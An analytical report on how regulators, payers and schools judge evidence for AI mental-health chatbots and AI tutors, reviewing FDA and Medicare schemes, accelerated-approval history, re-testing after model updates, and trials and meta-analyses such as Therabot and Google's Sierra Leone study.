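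The FDA had chosen four companies for its digital device pilot by 21 August 2026, two of them in mental health, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* (Becker's Behavioral Health). One is Limbic, whose AI voice agent delivers cognitive behavioural therapy to people with significant depression or anxiety. Its selection is notable because the FDA has not yet authorised any therapy chatbot.

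TEMPO works with ACCESS, a payment scheme in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, sets the terms in *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*. An organisation that treats someone for depression or anxiety can earn up to $180 in the first year and $90 in a follow-on year. Medicare holds back half of its share until the year ends. To earn the full amount, the organisation must get at least half of its patients to their targets and avoid a deduction for having too many of them start similar care elsewhere. A patient who starts with at least 10 points on a standard depression questionnaire has to improve by 5, and one who starts with at least 10 on the anxiety questionnaire has to improve by 4.

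Some of these rules are strict. Patients who drop out count as failures, for example, which removes the incentive to report only on those who stayed. Other rules are generous, such as the one that lets an organisation submit a patient's final score up to 180 days early and keep the credit if the patient later gets worse.

The main weakness is that the targets involve no comparison group. Suppose an organisation has 100 patients and earns full payment if 50 of them meet their targets. If 40 would have met them without the app, the organisation needs only ten more, and if 50 would have, it can earn full payment with an app that does nothing.

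Medicare has a comparison group of a kind. CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* says that a small share of applicants may be randomly assigned to go without the programme so that the agency can evaluate it. This comparison would show whether ACCESS as a whole helps, but not whether Limbic's voice agent does. With some extra work, it could show both. If 1,000 people used one app, and 100 similar applicants went without it and filled in the same questionnaires, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of about 0.3.

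The payments are also too small to fund much research. A $1 million trial would use up the full first-year payments for more than 5,500 patients, leaving nothing for their care. German makers can charge several times as much for three months. *‘The economics just don’t work’*, an article in Becker's Behavioral Health, gives the critics' view of the mental health rates.

### Schools that pay by results

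Some American school districts have signed similar contracts, mostly for human tutoring. The Southern Education Foundation, a charity that promotes these contracts, recommends that at least 40% of the price depend on students' results. In return, the district usually promises that students will attend enough sessions, since it would be unfair for tutors to lose money when a school event keeps students away.

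These contracts have the same weakness as ACCESS. Schools tend to choose students with low scores, and some of those students had a bad day at the first test and will do better on the next one whatever happens in between. A district with more students than places could choose among them at random and pay for the difference in scores between the students who got a place and those who didn't.

The four arrangements divide up the work differently.

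| Arrangement | Who collects the data | Who pays meanwhile | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| German provisional listing | The maker, under its study plan | Public insurers | The regulator, unless a court stops it |
| NICE early value assessment | The maker, with the services that use the product | Local services that choose to buy | NICE can withdraw its recommendation, and services can stop buying |
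| TEMPO with ACCESS | The maker for the FDA, and the care organisation for Medicare | Medicare and patients | The FDA, by enforcing the law again, and Medicare, by ending payment |
| School contract | Usually the district | The district | Either side, on the contract's terms |

In most of these arrangements the seller, or an organisation that earns money from the product, gathers the evidence. That is also true of drug trials, but drug companies have to register a trial in advance and give the FDA the detailed data.

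### Whether promised trials arrive

The longest record of conditional release comes from drug regulation. Since 1992 the FDA has granted "accelerated approval" to some drugs for serious conditions. The company shows that its drug affects a measure likely to predict a benefit, such as tumour size, and promises a further trial to confirm that patients live longer or feel better.

In September 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reported that the FDA had granted 278 of these approvals. Companies had not finished the confirmatory trials for 104 of them, and about a third of those 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date. Medicare and Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, had spent more than $18 billion in four years on drugs whose trials were late.

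Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (*JAMA*, 2024) followed 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs for more than five years. In 20 of them (43%), a confirmatory trial had shown that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still unresolved. At least nine of the 29 were therefore converted without evidence of either benefit. Regulators can thus relax the standard of proof when they grant regular approval, as well as when they first allow a drug onto the market.

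Even a product that clearly fails its confirmatory trial may stay on sale for years. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. In its confirmatory trial, which finished eight years later, about 11% of women gave birth before 35 weeks whether they received the drug or a placebo. The company fought to keep Makena on sale, and the FDA didn't withdraw approval until April 2023.

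In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval. The FDA must set conditions for the trial, which can include a completion date, and companies must report their progress every six months. Congress also gave the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing approval and made it illegal to neglect a required trial.

These changes help, but accelerated approval still doesn't expire automatically when a trial is late. The regulator has to act, as it had to under the 1938 drug law. German law sets a limit of 24 months, and despite the court cases, the regulator has removed 16 apps in about five years. TEMPO is closer to accelerated approval in this respect. The FDA plans to discuss a timetable with each company and hasn't announced a common deadline after which an unproven device must leave.

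### When the product changes during the trial

A chatbot, unlike a drug, may change before its trial ends. Many makers rent their language model from another company, which can replace and retire it within months.

Suppose a trial with 200 participants lasts a year and the maker changes the model every four months. If the researchers freeze the product, they get a clear result about a version that is no longer on sale. If they let it change, they measure an average of three versions. Two versions with an effect size of 0.6 and one with no effect would average 0.4, which looks like a success, and the maker might be selling the ineffective version when the result comes out. With about 33 people in each group per version, an effect would have to be about 0.7 or larger for the researchers to have at least an 80% chance of detecting it, so they probably couldn't tell the versions apart.

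An average over several versions is some evidence of whether the company updates its product well, but it can't show that the next update will be good.

Congress gave the FDA a partial answer for medical devices in the same 2022 law. A maker can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again, as long as the intended use stays within the plan and every test gives the required result.

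The maker of a depression chatbot might plan to retrain it every few months so that it misses fewer signs of suicidal thinking. The plan could require each new version to catch at least as many signs as the old one in a fixed set of test conversations, without raising many more false alarms. If a version failed, the maker would keep the old one.

Such a plan works well for a change that the maker can describe in advance. Replacing the whole language model is harder to cover, because the maker may not know what the new model will be like. The tests also usually measure the chatbot's replies rather than its users' health. They resemble the tumour measurements used for accelerated approval, which often failed to predict whether patients lived longer.

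### What a re-testing rule would need

A workable rule would have to separate small changes from those that could alter the benefit. Corrected spelling or a new colour scheme shouldn't require a trial. Re-testing should follow a new language model, a change in how the chatbot handles a crisis, a new group of users such as children, use for a new condition, or less supervision by clinicians. An AI tutor should also be re-tested after a change that gives students answers more readily, even if the company presents it as a convenience.

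The rule should also require a comparison of each new version with the last one that passed a trial, not just with the version before it. If every update can reduce the effect by 0.05 without triggering a test, eight updates could eliminate an effect of 0.4. An ordinary trial would be too small to detect any one of these losses, since an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 requires about 6,300 people in each group.

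The response should depend on the trigger. Fixed test conversations can catch obvious faults within days. If a new model passes them, the maker could give it to a random half of its users, leave the others on the old version, and compare their symptoms after eight weeks. To rule out a loss of more than 0.1, the maker would need about 1,600 people in each group if the versions are equally good. A popular app could easily recruit that many, but a small one might need to accept a wider margin. A new condition or age group would require a fresh trial against a proper comparator, because the old version's benefit was never shown in those people.

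The outcomes measured should match the original claim. For a therapy chatbot, that means measuring symptoms, daily functioning, crises, dropouts and whether users have given up other care. For a tutor, it means measuring what students can do without the app.

Routine data can help between trials. Under German rules that took effect on 1 February 2026, makers must supply data on the real-world benefits and use of their apps, according to Covington's *Germany Changes Rules for Digital Health Applications* (2026). Makers start sending the data to the regulator on 15 April 2027, according to GKV-Spitzenverband. The insurers' and makers' associations, which agree on little else, both call the measurements bureaucratic and expect to learn nothing from them. They have a point about proof of benefit, because the data have no comparison group. But if users of an app typically improve by 5 points and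 the figure drops to 3 just after an update, the regulator has a good reason to ask for a proper test.

Re-testing also needs a default, and the safest is to keep most users on the proven version until the new one passes. A maker that rents its model can promise this only if the supplier keeps the old model running long enough, so the maker would need that commitment in its contract before the trial begins.

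## What trials show about the benefits of mental health chatbots

How strict a rule should be depends partly on how likely a new chatbot is to work (p in the earlier formula). Researchers have run dozens of randomised trials of mental health chatbots. On average, these show a small benefit for depression and a less certain one for anxiety. The trials are much weaker evidence about the particular apps people can download today.

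### Where the 16% figure comes from

Critics of mental health chatbots often cite 16% as the share of language-model chatbots that have undergone rigorous tests of efficacy. SmarterArticles traces the usual wording of this claim to a preprint from April 2026. The number comes from a review in *World Psychiatry* by Hua, Siddals, Ma and colleagues (2025), who sorted 160 studies from 2020 to 2024 into three stages of testing.

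The first stage is bench testing, which checks the software without patients. *Psychological support for depression and anxiety across chronic illness contexts* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao this way, assessing their first replies to messages from 20 simulated patients. The second stage is a pilot to see whether people will use the chatbot. Researchers measure whether symptoms improve only in the third stage. Of the studies of language-model chatbots, 16% tested efficacy and 77% were still in early validation.

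The 16% is therefore a share of studies, not of products, so a chatbot studied ten times counts ten times and unstudied apps are left out. Across every type of chatbot, 47% of the studies, or about 75, tested efficacy. Even if each had tested a different app on public sale, they would have covered less than 0.4% of the roughly 20,000 AI mental health apps in Palmer and Schwan's estimate. The share of users whose app has been tested in a trial could be higher, since a few popular apps have most of the users.

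Hua and colleagues also found that many chatbots marketed as "AI-powered" ran on simple scripts. A trial of one "AI chatbot" may therefore be poor evidence about another that works differently.

### The Therabot trial

Therabot, the experimental chatbot from Jacobson's team at Dartmouth College, is generative, meaning it composes its own replies. Older chatbots such as Woebot mostly chose from replies people had written in advance.

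In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use the chatbot Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), users spent about six hours with it on average, and almost three quarters of them were receiving no medication or other therapy.

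Among users with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51%. Anxiety symptoms fell by 31% in those with generalised anxiety, and concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% in those at risk of an eating disorder.

These percentages describe only the people who had the chatbot. Depression scores also fell among people on the waiting list, by 4.2 points in eight weeks compared with 7.9 points for Therabot's users, according to the trial paper in *NEJM AI*. So about half of the improvement in depression would probably have happened without the chatbot. For the other two conditions, people on the waiting list improved a little over a third as much as Therabot's users. The differences between the groups were statistically significant for all three conditions at both four and eight weeks.

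Comparing Therabot with a waiting list accounts for improvement that comes with time, but it can't show what about Therabot helped. Therabot's users also got daily prompts and the hope that a new treatment would work, and a workbook with daily reminders might have done much of the same good. People on a waiting list may also put off seeking other help because they expect treatment soon, which would make the chatbot look better than it is. Still, a comparison with no treatment is relevant for people who have no other care.

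Jacobson told Dartmouth that the results were comparable to those of gold-standard cognitive therapy. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to a therapist, so he was comparing Therabot's users with patients in other studies, whose illness may have been milder or more severe.

The trial also tested more than software. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct the chatbot, for instance after it gave medical advice. That is about one intervention for every four users. Heinz, the lead author, said that no generative AI was ready to work in mental health fully autonomously. In August 2026 Therabot was still available only in approved studies, and he couldn't say when or whether it would go on sale, according to Hughes (2026), in *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?*

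### The average of 39 trials

*Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots* (Sohn, Ha and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of 39 randomised trials published between 2017 and October 2025. It found an average effect size of 0.31 for depression and 0.28 for anxiety. *Conversational Agent Interventions for Mental Health Problems* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2023) had found almost the same averages, 0.29 and 0.27, in trials from before ChatGPT.

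With an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, the average chatbot user ends up better off than about 62% of the comparison group. On a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, with a standard deviation of 5, the difference is about 1.5 points. If 40 of every 100 people would recover without a chatbot, about 52 would recover with one, so roughly one user in eight recovers because of it. That benefit is well worth having from a cheap app that reaches millions of people, but it is a poor reason for someone with severe depression to give up a treatment that works.

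The true average may be smaller. Sohn and colleagues rated 35 of the 39 trials at high risk of bias, mainly because participants could tell which group they were in and scored their own symptoms. Hopeful participants may well have exaggerated their improvement. Trials of talking therapy have the same problem, so the ratings don't mean the researchers were careless.

Smaller trials also tended to report larger effects on depression, which could mean that small trials with disappointing results went unpublished. The statistical test for this pattern is unreliable when results vary this much, and other reviews give some reason to doubt that unpublished trials distort the estimates much. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, which covers 21 studies of adolescents and young adults, found the same pattern, but correcting for it barely changed the estimated effect of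 0.35. In *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention*, a meta-analysis of 15 trials, the higher-quality trials reported larger effects.

The evidence on anxiety is less consistent. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (2026) pools eight trials that measured anxiety and finds an effect of 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval that rules out a benefit much above 0.15. For depression, it finds an effect of 0.40 across ten trials. The maker of a chatbot that teaches cognitive behavioural exercises therefore has much better grounds to expect it to help with depression than with anxiety.

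### Who benefits

Sohn and colleagues found that the effect size for depression was 0.64 in clinical groups, 0.34 in people with milder problems and 0.07 in the general population. They conclude that chatbots help more when people are more depressed.

This may be right, but "clinical" is a broad category in their analysis. The ten clinical trials include patients with diabetes, Parkinson's disease, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic pain. Only two recruited people because they had been diagnosed with depression or had serious symptoms of it. One was the Therabot trial, and the other enrolled 17 teenagers. The 0.64 figure is therefore weak evidence about major depression, the condition for which a useless chatbot could do the most damage.

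The result for the general population is more reliable. Its confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 0.15, so any average benefit is probably tiny. People with few symptoms have little room to improve, but a chatbot might still help them in ways that a depression questionnaire doesn't measure.

### Does generative AI add anything?

Most of these trials tested chatbots with prepared replies. Sohn and colleagues included only eight trials of generative chatbots, and the average benefit in those was not statistically significant, perhaps because there were so few.

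*Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 14 trials of generative chatbots and found an effect size of 0.30, with a confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.59. Some of the trials had little to do with therapy. In one, doctors used ChatGPT to help explain knee surgery to 55 patients, and in another, students on a spoken English course practised with a chatbot. Both trials measured anxiety, but neither helps much in judging a chatbot for people in distress.

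A later, larger analysis in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* covered 20 trials and found effects of 0.21 for depression and 0.14 for anxiety, according to *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026). The anxiety result was not significant, and the depression result lost significance under a stricter calculation. Only two of the trials had a low risk of bias, and few followed people for more than three months.

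The most direct way to find out what generative AI adds is to compare chatbots with and without it. Woebot's maker did this in 2023 with 160 people, as described in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*. Half got a version with generative features and half got the rule-based one. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew who had which, so blinding is possible in chatbot trials, at least when both groups use a chatbot. But the trial lasted two weeks and focused on safety and user experience, so it couldn't settle whether the generative features relieved depression.

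### How likely a new chatbot is to work

Results vary so much between trials that the average effect of 0.3 more likely comes from some chatbots helping a lot and others doing nothing than from every chatbot helping a little.

*Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* (2026) reports an average effect of 0.46 across 11 trials, but estimates that a future trial in a similar setting might find anything from a benefit of 1.50 to a loss of 0.58. If effects roughly follow a bell curve, a new chatbot has about an 80% chance of doing better than its comparator, and about a 70% chance of doing better by at least 0.2.

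Those odds easily justify a low-risk app, which had a threshold of 20% in the earlier example. They fall short of the 80% threshold for a depression treatment, unless even the slightest benefit counts as working. They are probably also too high for an untested product, because companies with promising chatbots have more reason to run trials and many of these trials used weak comparators.

### Stronger comparators and longer trials

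Two randomised trials published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2026 used a stronger comparison than a waiting list, and their results differ sharply.

In the first trial, university students with psychological distress used a conversational AI platform or attended face-to-face group therapy. After 12 weeks, the AI group had lower anxiety scores, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). This is a strong result because group therapy is a real treatment and three months is a long trial for this field. In Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, the investigators cautiously describe the chatbot as "likely best suited as an adjunct or early intervention tool".

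The second trial found no benefit. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial of 400 Americans from racial and ethnic minorities who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half got a generative chatbot for maternal health, and the other half got a children's book every month. After a year, depression scores differed by 0.23 points and anxiety scores by 0.10, both well within the range of chance. The confidence intervals rule out an average benefit of much more than one point on either questionnaire. The chatbot also made no significant difference to emergency visits, postpartum check-ups, contraception or sleep.

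This was one of the longest trials of a generative chatbot, and its result should count against giving such a chatbot to every new parent to prevent depression. It is weaker evidence about treating depression, because participants didn't need symptoms to take part and the chatbot covered maternal health in general. The result fits the near-zero effect that Sohn and colleagues found in the general population.

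Woebot did fairly well against active comparators. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* describes a two-week trial in which Woebot reduced depression more than a self-help e-book did, with an effect size of 0.44. In a four-week trial, it did about as well as a group led by a clinician, although that comparison had no significance test. The e-book effect is much larger than the 0.1 in the invented workbook example near the start, so a stronger comparator doesn't always eliminate the benefit.

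Chatbots may have less of an advantage over another conversation program than over little or no treatment. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a meta-analysis of trials with university students, found effects of about 0.4 on depression and anxiety when the comparison group got little or nothing. Two comparisons with another conversation program showed no reliable advantage for depression, and the confidence interval was wide enough to include both a large benefit and a large loss. Sohn and colleagues found no significant difference between trials with weak and strong comparators, but their trials varied too much to settle the question.

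### The products people can get

The public can't use most of the best-tested chatbots. Woebot appears in four of the 39 trials that Sohn and colleagues analysed, more than any other product, but its maker has retired it. Therabot has never been on sale.

Ash is on sale, but the published evidence for it is much weaker. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), two of whom work for Ash's maker, describe their uncontrolled study of Ash users as a feasibility pilot. Wysa's trial in people with chronic diseases was small and short.

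General-purpose chatbots probably have far more users than any of these, but there is even less evidence about them. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (2026) compared a purpose-built therapy chatbot with a general-purpose one based on GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and with a group that only filled in questionnaires. A trial designed this way could show whether people in distress need a special product at all. But this one was a pilot, meant to give preliminary estimates, and its participants were not seeking treatment.

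### Which claims would pass

The table compares some possible claims with the standards for drugs, devices and advertising. The verdicts are estimates based on published evidence, and a company may have better evidence that it hasn't published.

| Claim | Drug approval | Device authorisation | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot, with staff supervision, reduces depression in adults | No | Possibly, after a trial with a stronger comparator | Yes, if the advertisement mentions the supervision and the waiting list |
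| The AI platform in the student trial reduces anxiety in distressed students | No, unless a second trial or other strong evidence confirms it | Possibly, with good safety data | Yes, for students like those in the trial |
| Wysa relieves depression in people with arthritis or diabetes | No | Probably not | Perhaps, if the advertisement makes clear how small and short the trial was |
| Ash relieves depression | No | No | No |
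| ChatGPT relieves depression | No | No | No |

The evidence for Therabot falls short of the standard for drug approval because its only trial spread 210 people across three mental health conditions and used a waiting list as the comparison. The FDA can accept trials of similar drugs as confirmation, so Therabot's makers might cite trials of other chatbots. They would first have to show that chatbots can be as similar as drugs of the same class, and the wide variation in trial results suggests that many are not.

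Device authorisation is closer. A version of Therabot that doctors prescribed and supervised would resemble the hypothetical chatbot the FDA's advisers discussed, and the existing trial would count as valid scientific evidence. But that trial lacked the stronger comparator the advisers wanted. The safety data they asked for are also scarce across the field, since 23 of the 39 trials in Sohn and colleagues' analysis reported no systematic safety monitoring or data on adverse events.

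Evidence used in advertising has to match the claim and the product. Slingshot couldn't rely on the average result of 39 trials to advertise Ash, because none of them tested Ash.

The FDA requires no proof for claims that a chatbot helps with everyday stress, and these claims are among the least well supported. *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention* found no significant effect on stress after adjusting for publication bias. A stress app's customers are also probably more like the general population, in which chatbots barely reduced depression, than like Therabot's patients.

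## What trials show about AI in teaching

Researchers can test an AI tutor more objectively than a therapy chatbot, because an exam answer is right or wrong whatever the student hoped for, but few have done it well so far. Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University drew on a collection of 1,686 papers about AI and schools for their November review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), and found 52 that could test cause and effect.

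That is only 3%, but many of the other papers describe how people use AI and don't try to measure its effect. A fairer figure is the share of trials and quasi-experiments that met the reviewers' standard. The collection gained 201 of these studies between October 2025 and June 2026, and 32 of them, about one in six, met the standard. A language model did the first round of screening, so the reviewers may have missed some good studies.

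Much of the research on students took place in universities and colleges. Only five of the studies tested AI tools on students in American schools, and all five are new since the previous edition in March. Researchers also don't know whether gains last, since the follow-up tests that still found gains came within about a week.

### AI that explains and AI that does the work

Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help students who use it to understand new material than those who use it to produce their work, though neither use helps consistently.

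Brazilian undergraduates who used AI finished a presentation faster but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. A study of an American maths platform found that after ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on text problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs. They also did worse on text problems relative to graph problems in supervised tests, probably because a chatbot had done some of their practice.

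The results for AI that explains are better but mixed. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, some with a general-purpose chatbot and some without. The chatbot group scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on tests taken without AI, and the gain was still there a week later. But several other studies in the Stanford review found AI tutors and hint systems no better than ordinary reading material or practice software.

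The distinction between the two uses is also partly guesswork. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, students who mostly had the AI draft their essays wrote better ones with it, but the advantage disappeared when they had to write without it. Those students chose to work that way, though, and may already have differed from the rest. A more reliable test would randomly assign some students to ask only for explanations and others to ask for finished answers.

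A school can't assume that a tutor works just because it withholds answers. In an experiment with 199 American college students, those who immediately got the answer and an explanation learnt more than those whose chatbot first offered encouragement and hints.

### Better practice, worse exams

An experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in a Turkish high school shows how much a trial's results depend on what researchers measure. Students practised maths in four 90-minute sessions. Some used a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, some used a version that followed teachers' guidance and gave hints instead of answers, and the rest had no AI. Everyone then took the same exam without AI.

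According to Ramirez (2026), students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than those without AI, and students with the hint-giving version did 127% better. On the exam, the ordinary-chatbot group scored 17% lower than the students who had never had a chatbot, and the hint group scored about the same as them.

A company that sold the hint-giving version could therefore truthfully advertise a 127% improvement in practice scores, although its customers would do no better in the exam. Testing students after the app is closed, as the American Psychological Association advises, would reveal the lack of improvement.

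Contractor and Reyes also tested students without AI and found a benefit from a general-purpose chatbot. Their undergraduates were reading up on a new topic, while the Turkish students were solving problems that the chatbot could solve for them. That may explain the different results, but the experiments also differed in age group, subject and country.

### Google's trial in Sierra Leone

In *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), Google describes its trial of Guided Learning, a feature of its Gemini chatbot that is meant to lead students through a problem with questions. The trial involved 1,763 students in 48 maths classes at 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned half of the classes to use Gemini in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. The other classes had their usual lessons.

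The classes with Gemini gained 0.26 standard deviations more, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. Google equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress, but it is comparing the gain with typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, where students often learn little in a year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

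*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that Google ran this trial of its own product with a partner, Fab AI, and the support of Sierra Leone's education ministry. Google had an obvious interest in a good result, but it took sensible precautions. It registered its analysis plan in advance and hired an outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, to write the tests and score them without knowing which students had used Gemini.

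The bigger difficulty is working out what caused the gain. Teachers in the Gemini classes set the goals for each lesson, put students in pairs, and led a discussion afterwards. Teachers in the other classes had the same training but did not teach these lessons. Some of the gain may have come from the lesson plan or students' excitement about the devices. Google itself writes that the teachers' contributions were as essential as the technology.

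Stronger students also gained more. The estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 for a student who started one standard deviation above average and about 0.06 for one who started the same distance below. A school that wanted to help its weakest students would have much less reason to buy Gemini than the average gain suggests.

Google Cloud already uses the trial in its marketing, under a heading that properly limits the claim to maths in Sierra Leone. The claim would be harder to defend if Google dropped the country's name, because in a school with plenty of qualified maths teachers, Gemini would be compared with a stronger alternative.

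### Khan Academy in Tennessee

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested an AI tutor for much longer and in more ordinary conditions. The tutor, Khanmigo, gives hints and asks questions instead of supplying answers. It was developed by Khan Academy, a nonprofit with a website of lessons and exercises. The trial ran for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, during daily sessions for students who had fallen behind in maths. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades continued with a mix of small-group teaching, worksheets and other maths software without an AI tutor.

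Students in the chosen grades gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more over a school year, which would move an average student up about three percentiles. Some students left the sessions partway through because they had caught up. Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.14 standard deviations for a student who took part for a full year.

The trial's funders were the Smith Richardson Foundation, two Canadian research councils and J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials. Khan Academy supplied data and guidance on the software but did not design or run the trial. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, its founder, prefers to "anchor on" the 0.14. That figure is reasonable for a parent whose child will attend all year, but a district that expects the usual number of students to join or leave during the year should plan on the lower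 one.

Neither figure shows that the AI tutor helped. Earlier non-randomized research on Khan Academy without Khanmigo found similar gains per hour of practice. Students also made little use of the tutor. The median student messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. To measure what Khanmigo adds, researchers would need a third group that used Khan Academy alone.

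Oreopoulos and Low published their trial a month before New York's mayor complained that he had not seen independent evidence of a benefit for younger students. He could fairly reply that the trial shows a small benefit from a package that includes AI, and that the AI may not have contributed to it.

A small benefit can be worth paying for if it is cheap enough. The Khan Academy programme cost about $15 per student per year, or about $21 for each tenth of a standard deviation gained. Good human tutoring raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations but often costs several thousand dollars. At $3,000, each tenth of a standard deviation costs $1,000. A student who is two years behind still needs more than Khan Academy provided in this trial.

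### A university tests its own tutor

The University of Maryland had built an AI assistant and was considering offering it to all 40,000 students. Its provost, Jennifer King Rice, first asked Jing Liu, who runs a research centre there, to study it (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). Rice also co-wrote the resulting paper. The university had a stake in the product, so it deserves credit for publishing a result that made the product look bad.

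*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a trial from the autumn of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add an AI tutor to their course websites, while the other 15 taught the same or similar courses without it. Among sections of the same course, students with access got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower, and their participation in online activities such as quizzes and discussions was 0.90 standard deviations lower. Across all 2,379 students, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The estimated losses were more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to college.

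These are large effects for a product that few students used. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and that about 40% of those had a single session. It isn't believable that the whole drop of 0.37 came from that 15%, because each of them would then have lost about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%.

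So something else must have lowered the grades. Students may have taken an official AI assistant as permission to use ChatGPT, or instructors may have changed how they taught once they had the assistant. Chance is also a serious possibility, because the researchers assigned 30 instructors to groups rather than assigning the 2,379 students individually. A few strict graders in one group could have produced much of the difference.

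Schools can also learn little from the trial about careful tutoring. The assistant had a mode that guided students towards an answer, but only two instructors had it switched on at the end of term. In the other sections, it simply answered questions.

A different approach did much better. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed their own uses of AI for their classes, and students' scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations, though the confidence interval is again wide, from 0.06 to 0.59. The researchers mostly used supervised pen-and-paper exams, where students could not use a chatbot.

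How an AI tutor reaches students may matter as much as how well it explains things. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains. The tutored students had a session as part of the study, whereas students in Tennessee and Maryland had to ask for help themselves, and most rarely did.

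### The dispute over the meta-analyses

Thirty-nine meta-analyses of AI in education all report substantial benefits. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports that Patrick O'Neill, who teaches at a community college in Indiana, audited 14 of them. Other researchers had cited those 14 papers more than 3,000 times. O'Neill concluded that "none of the examined meta-analyses provided a valid basis" for its claims, according to his paper as quoted by NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado.

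One flaw is that many of the underlying studies did not isolate the effect of AI. In one, nursing students studied for three hours a week with an instructor who used AI, and researchers compared them with students who had no study sessions. The first group would probably have done better than the second even without AI. In another, students who played video games and answered AI-generated questions outscored students who did neither.

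Another flaw is publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish good results and leave out disappointing ones. O'Neill found that two thirds of the calls for papers on AI in education specifically invited research on its benefits. Suppose researchers run 100 trials of a useless tutor, with 25 students in each group. Two or three will show a statistically significant benefit by luck, and in trials this small, only effects larger than half a standard deviation are significant. If journals publish only those trials, a meta-analysis will show a larger effect for the useless tutor than for good human tutoring.

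A journal in the Nature group has retracted a meta-analysis that reported that ChatGPT improved students' learning. Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published the paper in May 2025, and the journal withdrew it almost a year later, after two Norwegian scholars complained, according to 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*. By then, the paper had had plenty of time to influence schools.

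O'Neill is now conducting his own meta-analysis, and Barshay reports that its 44 well-designed experiments show far less favourable results than the published reviews. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, a separate reanalysis of 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses, finds that correcting for publication bias reduces the average effect by roughly two-thirds, to about 0.20.

An effect of 0.20 would still be useful, and it is close to what Google found in Sierra Leone. But the results vary so widely that the average is a poor guide to any one product. The average combines tutors, essay helpers and quiz generators. Correcting for publication bias also can't fix studies that made the wrong comparison.

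### The Accelerate evaluations

Schools need to know about particular products, and Accelerate, an American education nonprofit, has begun to fund research on them. Its *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) describes independent quasi-experiments that followed about 21,000 students in fourteen states during the 2025–26 school year. The studies directly address publication bias because the companies agreed to take part before anyone knew the results, and Accelerate has promised to publish every study, including the disappointing ones.

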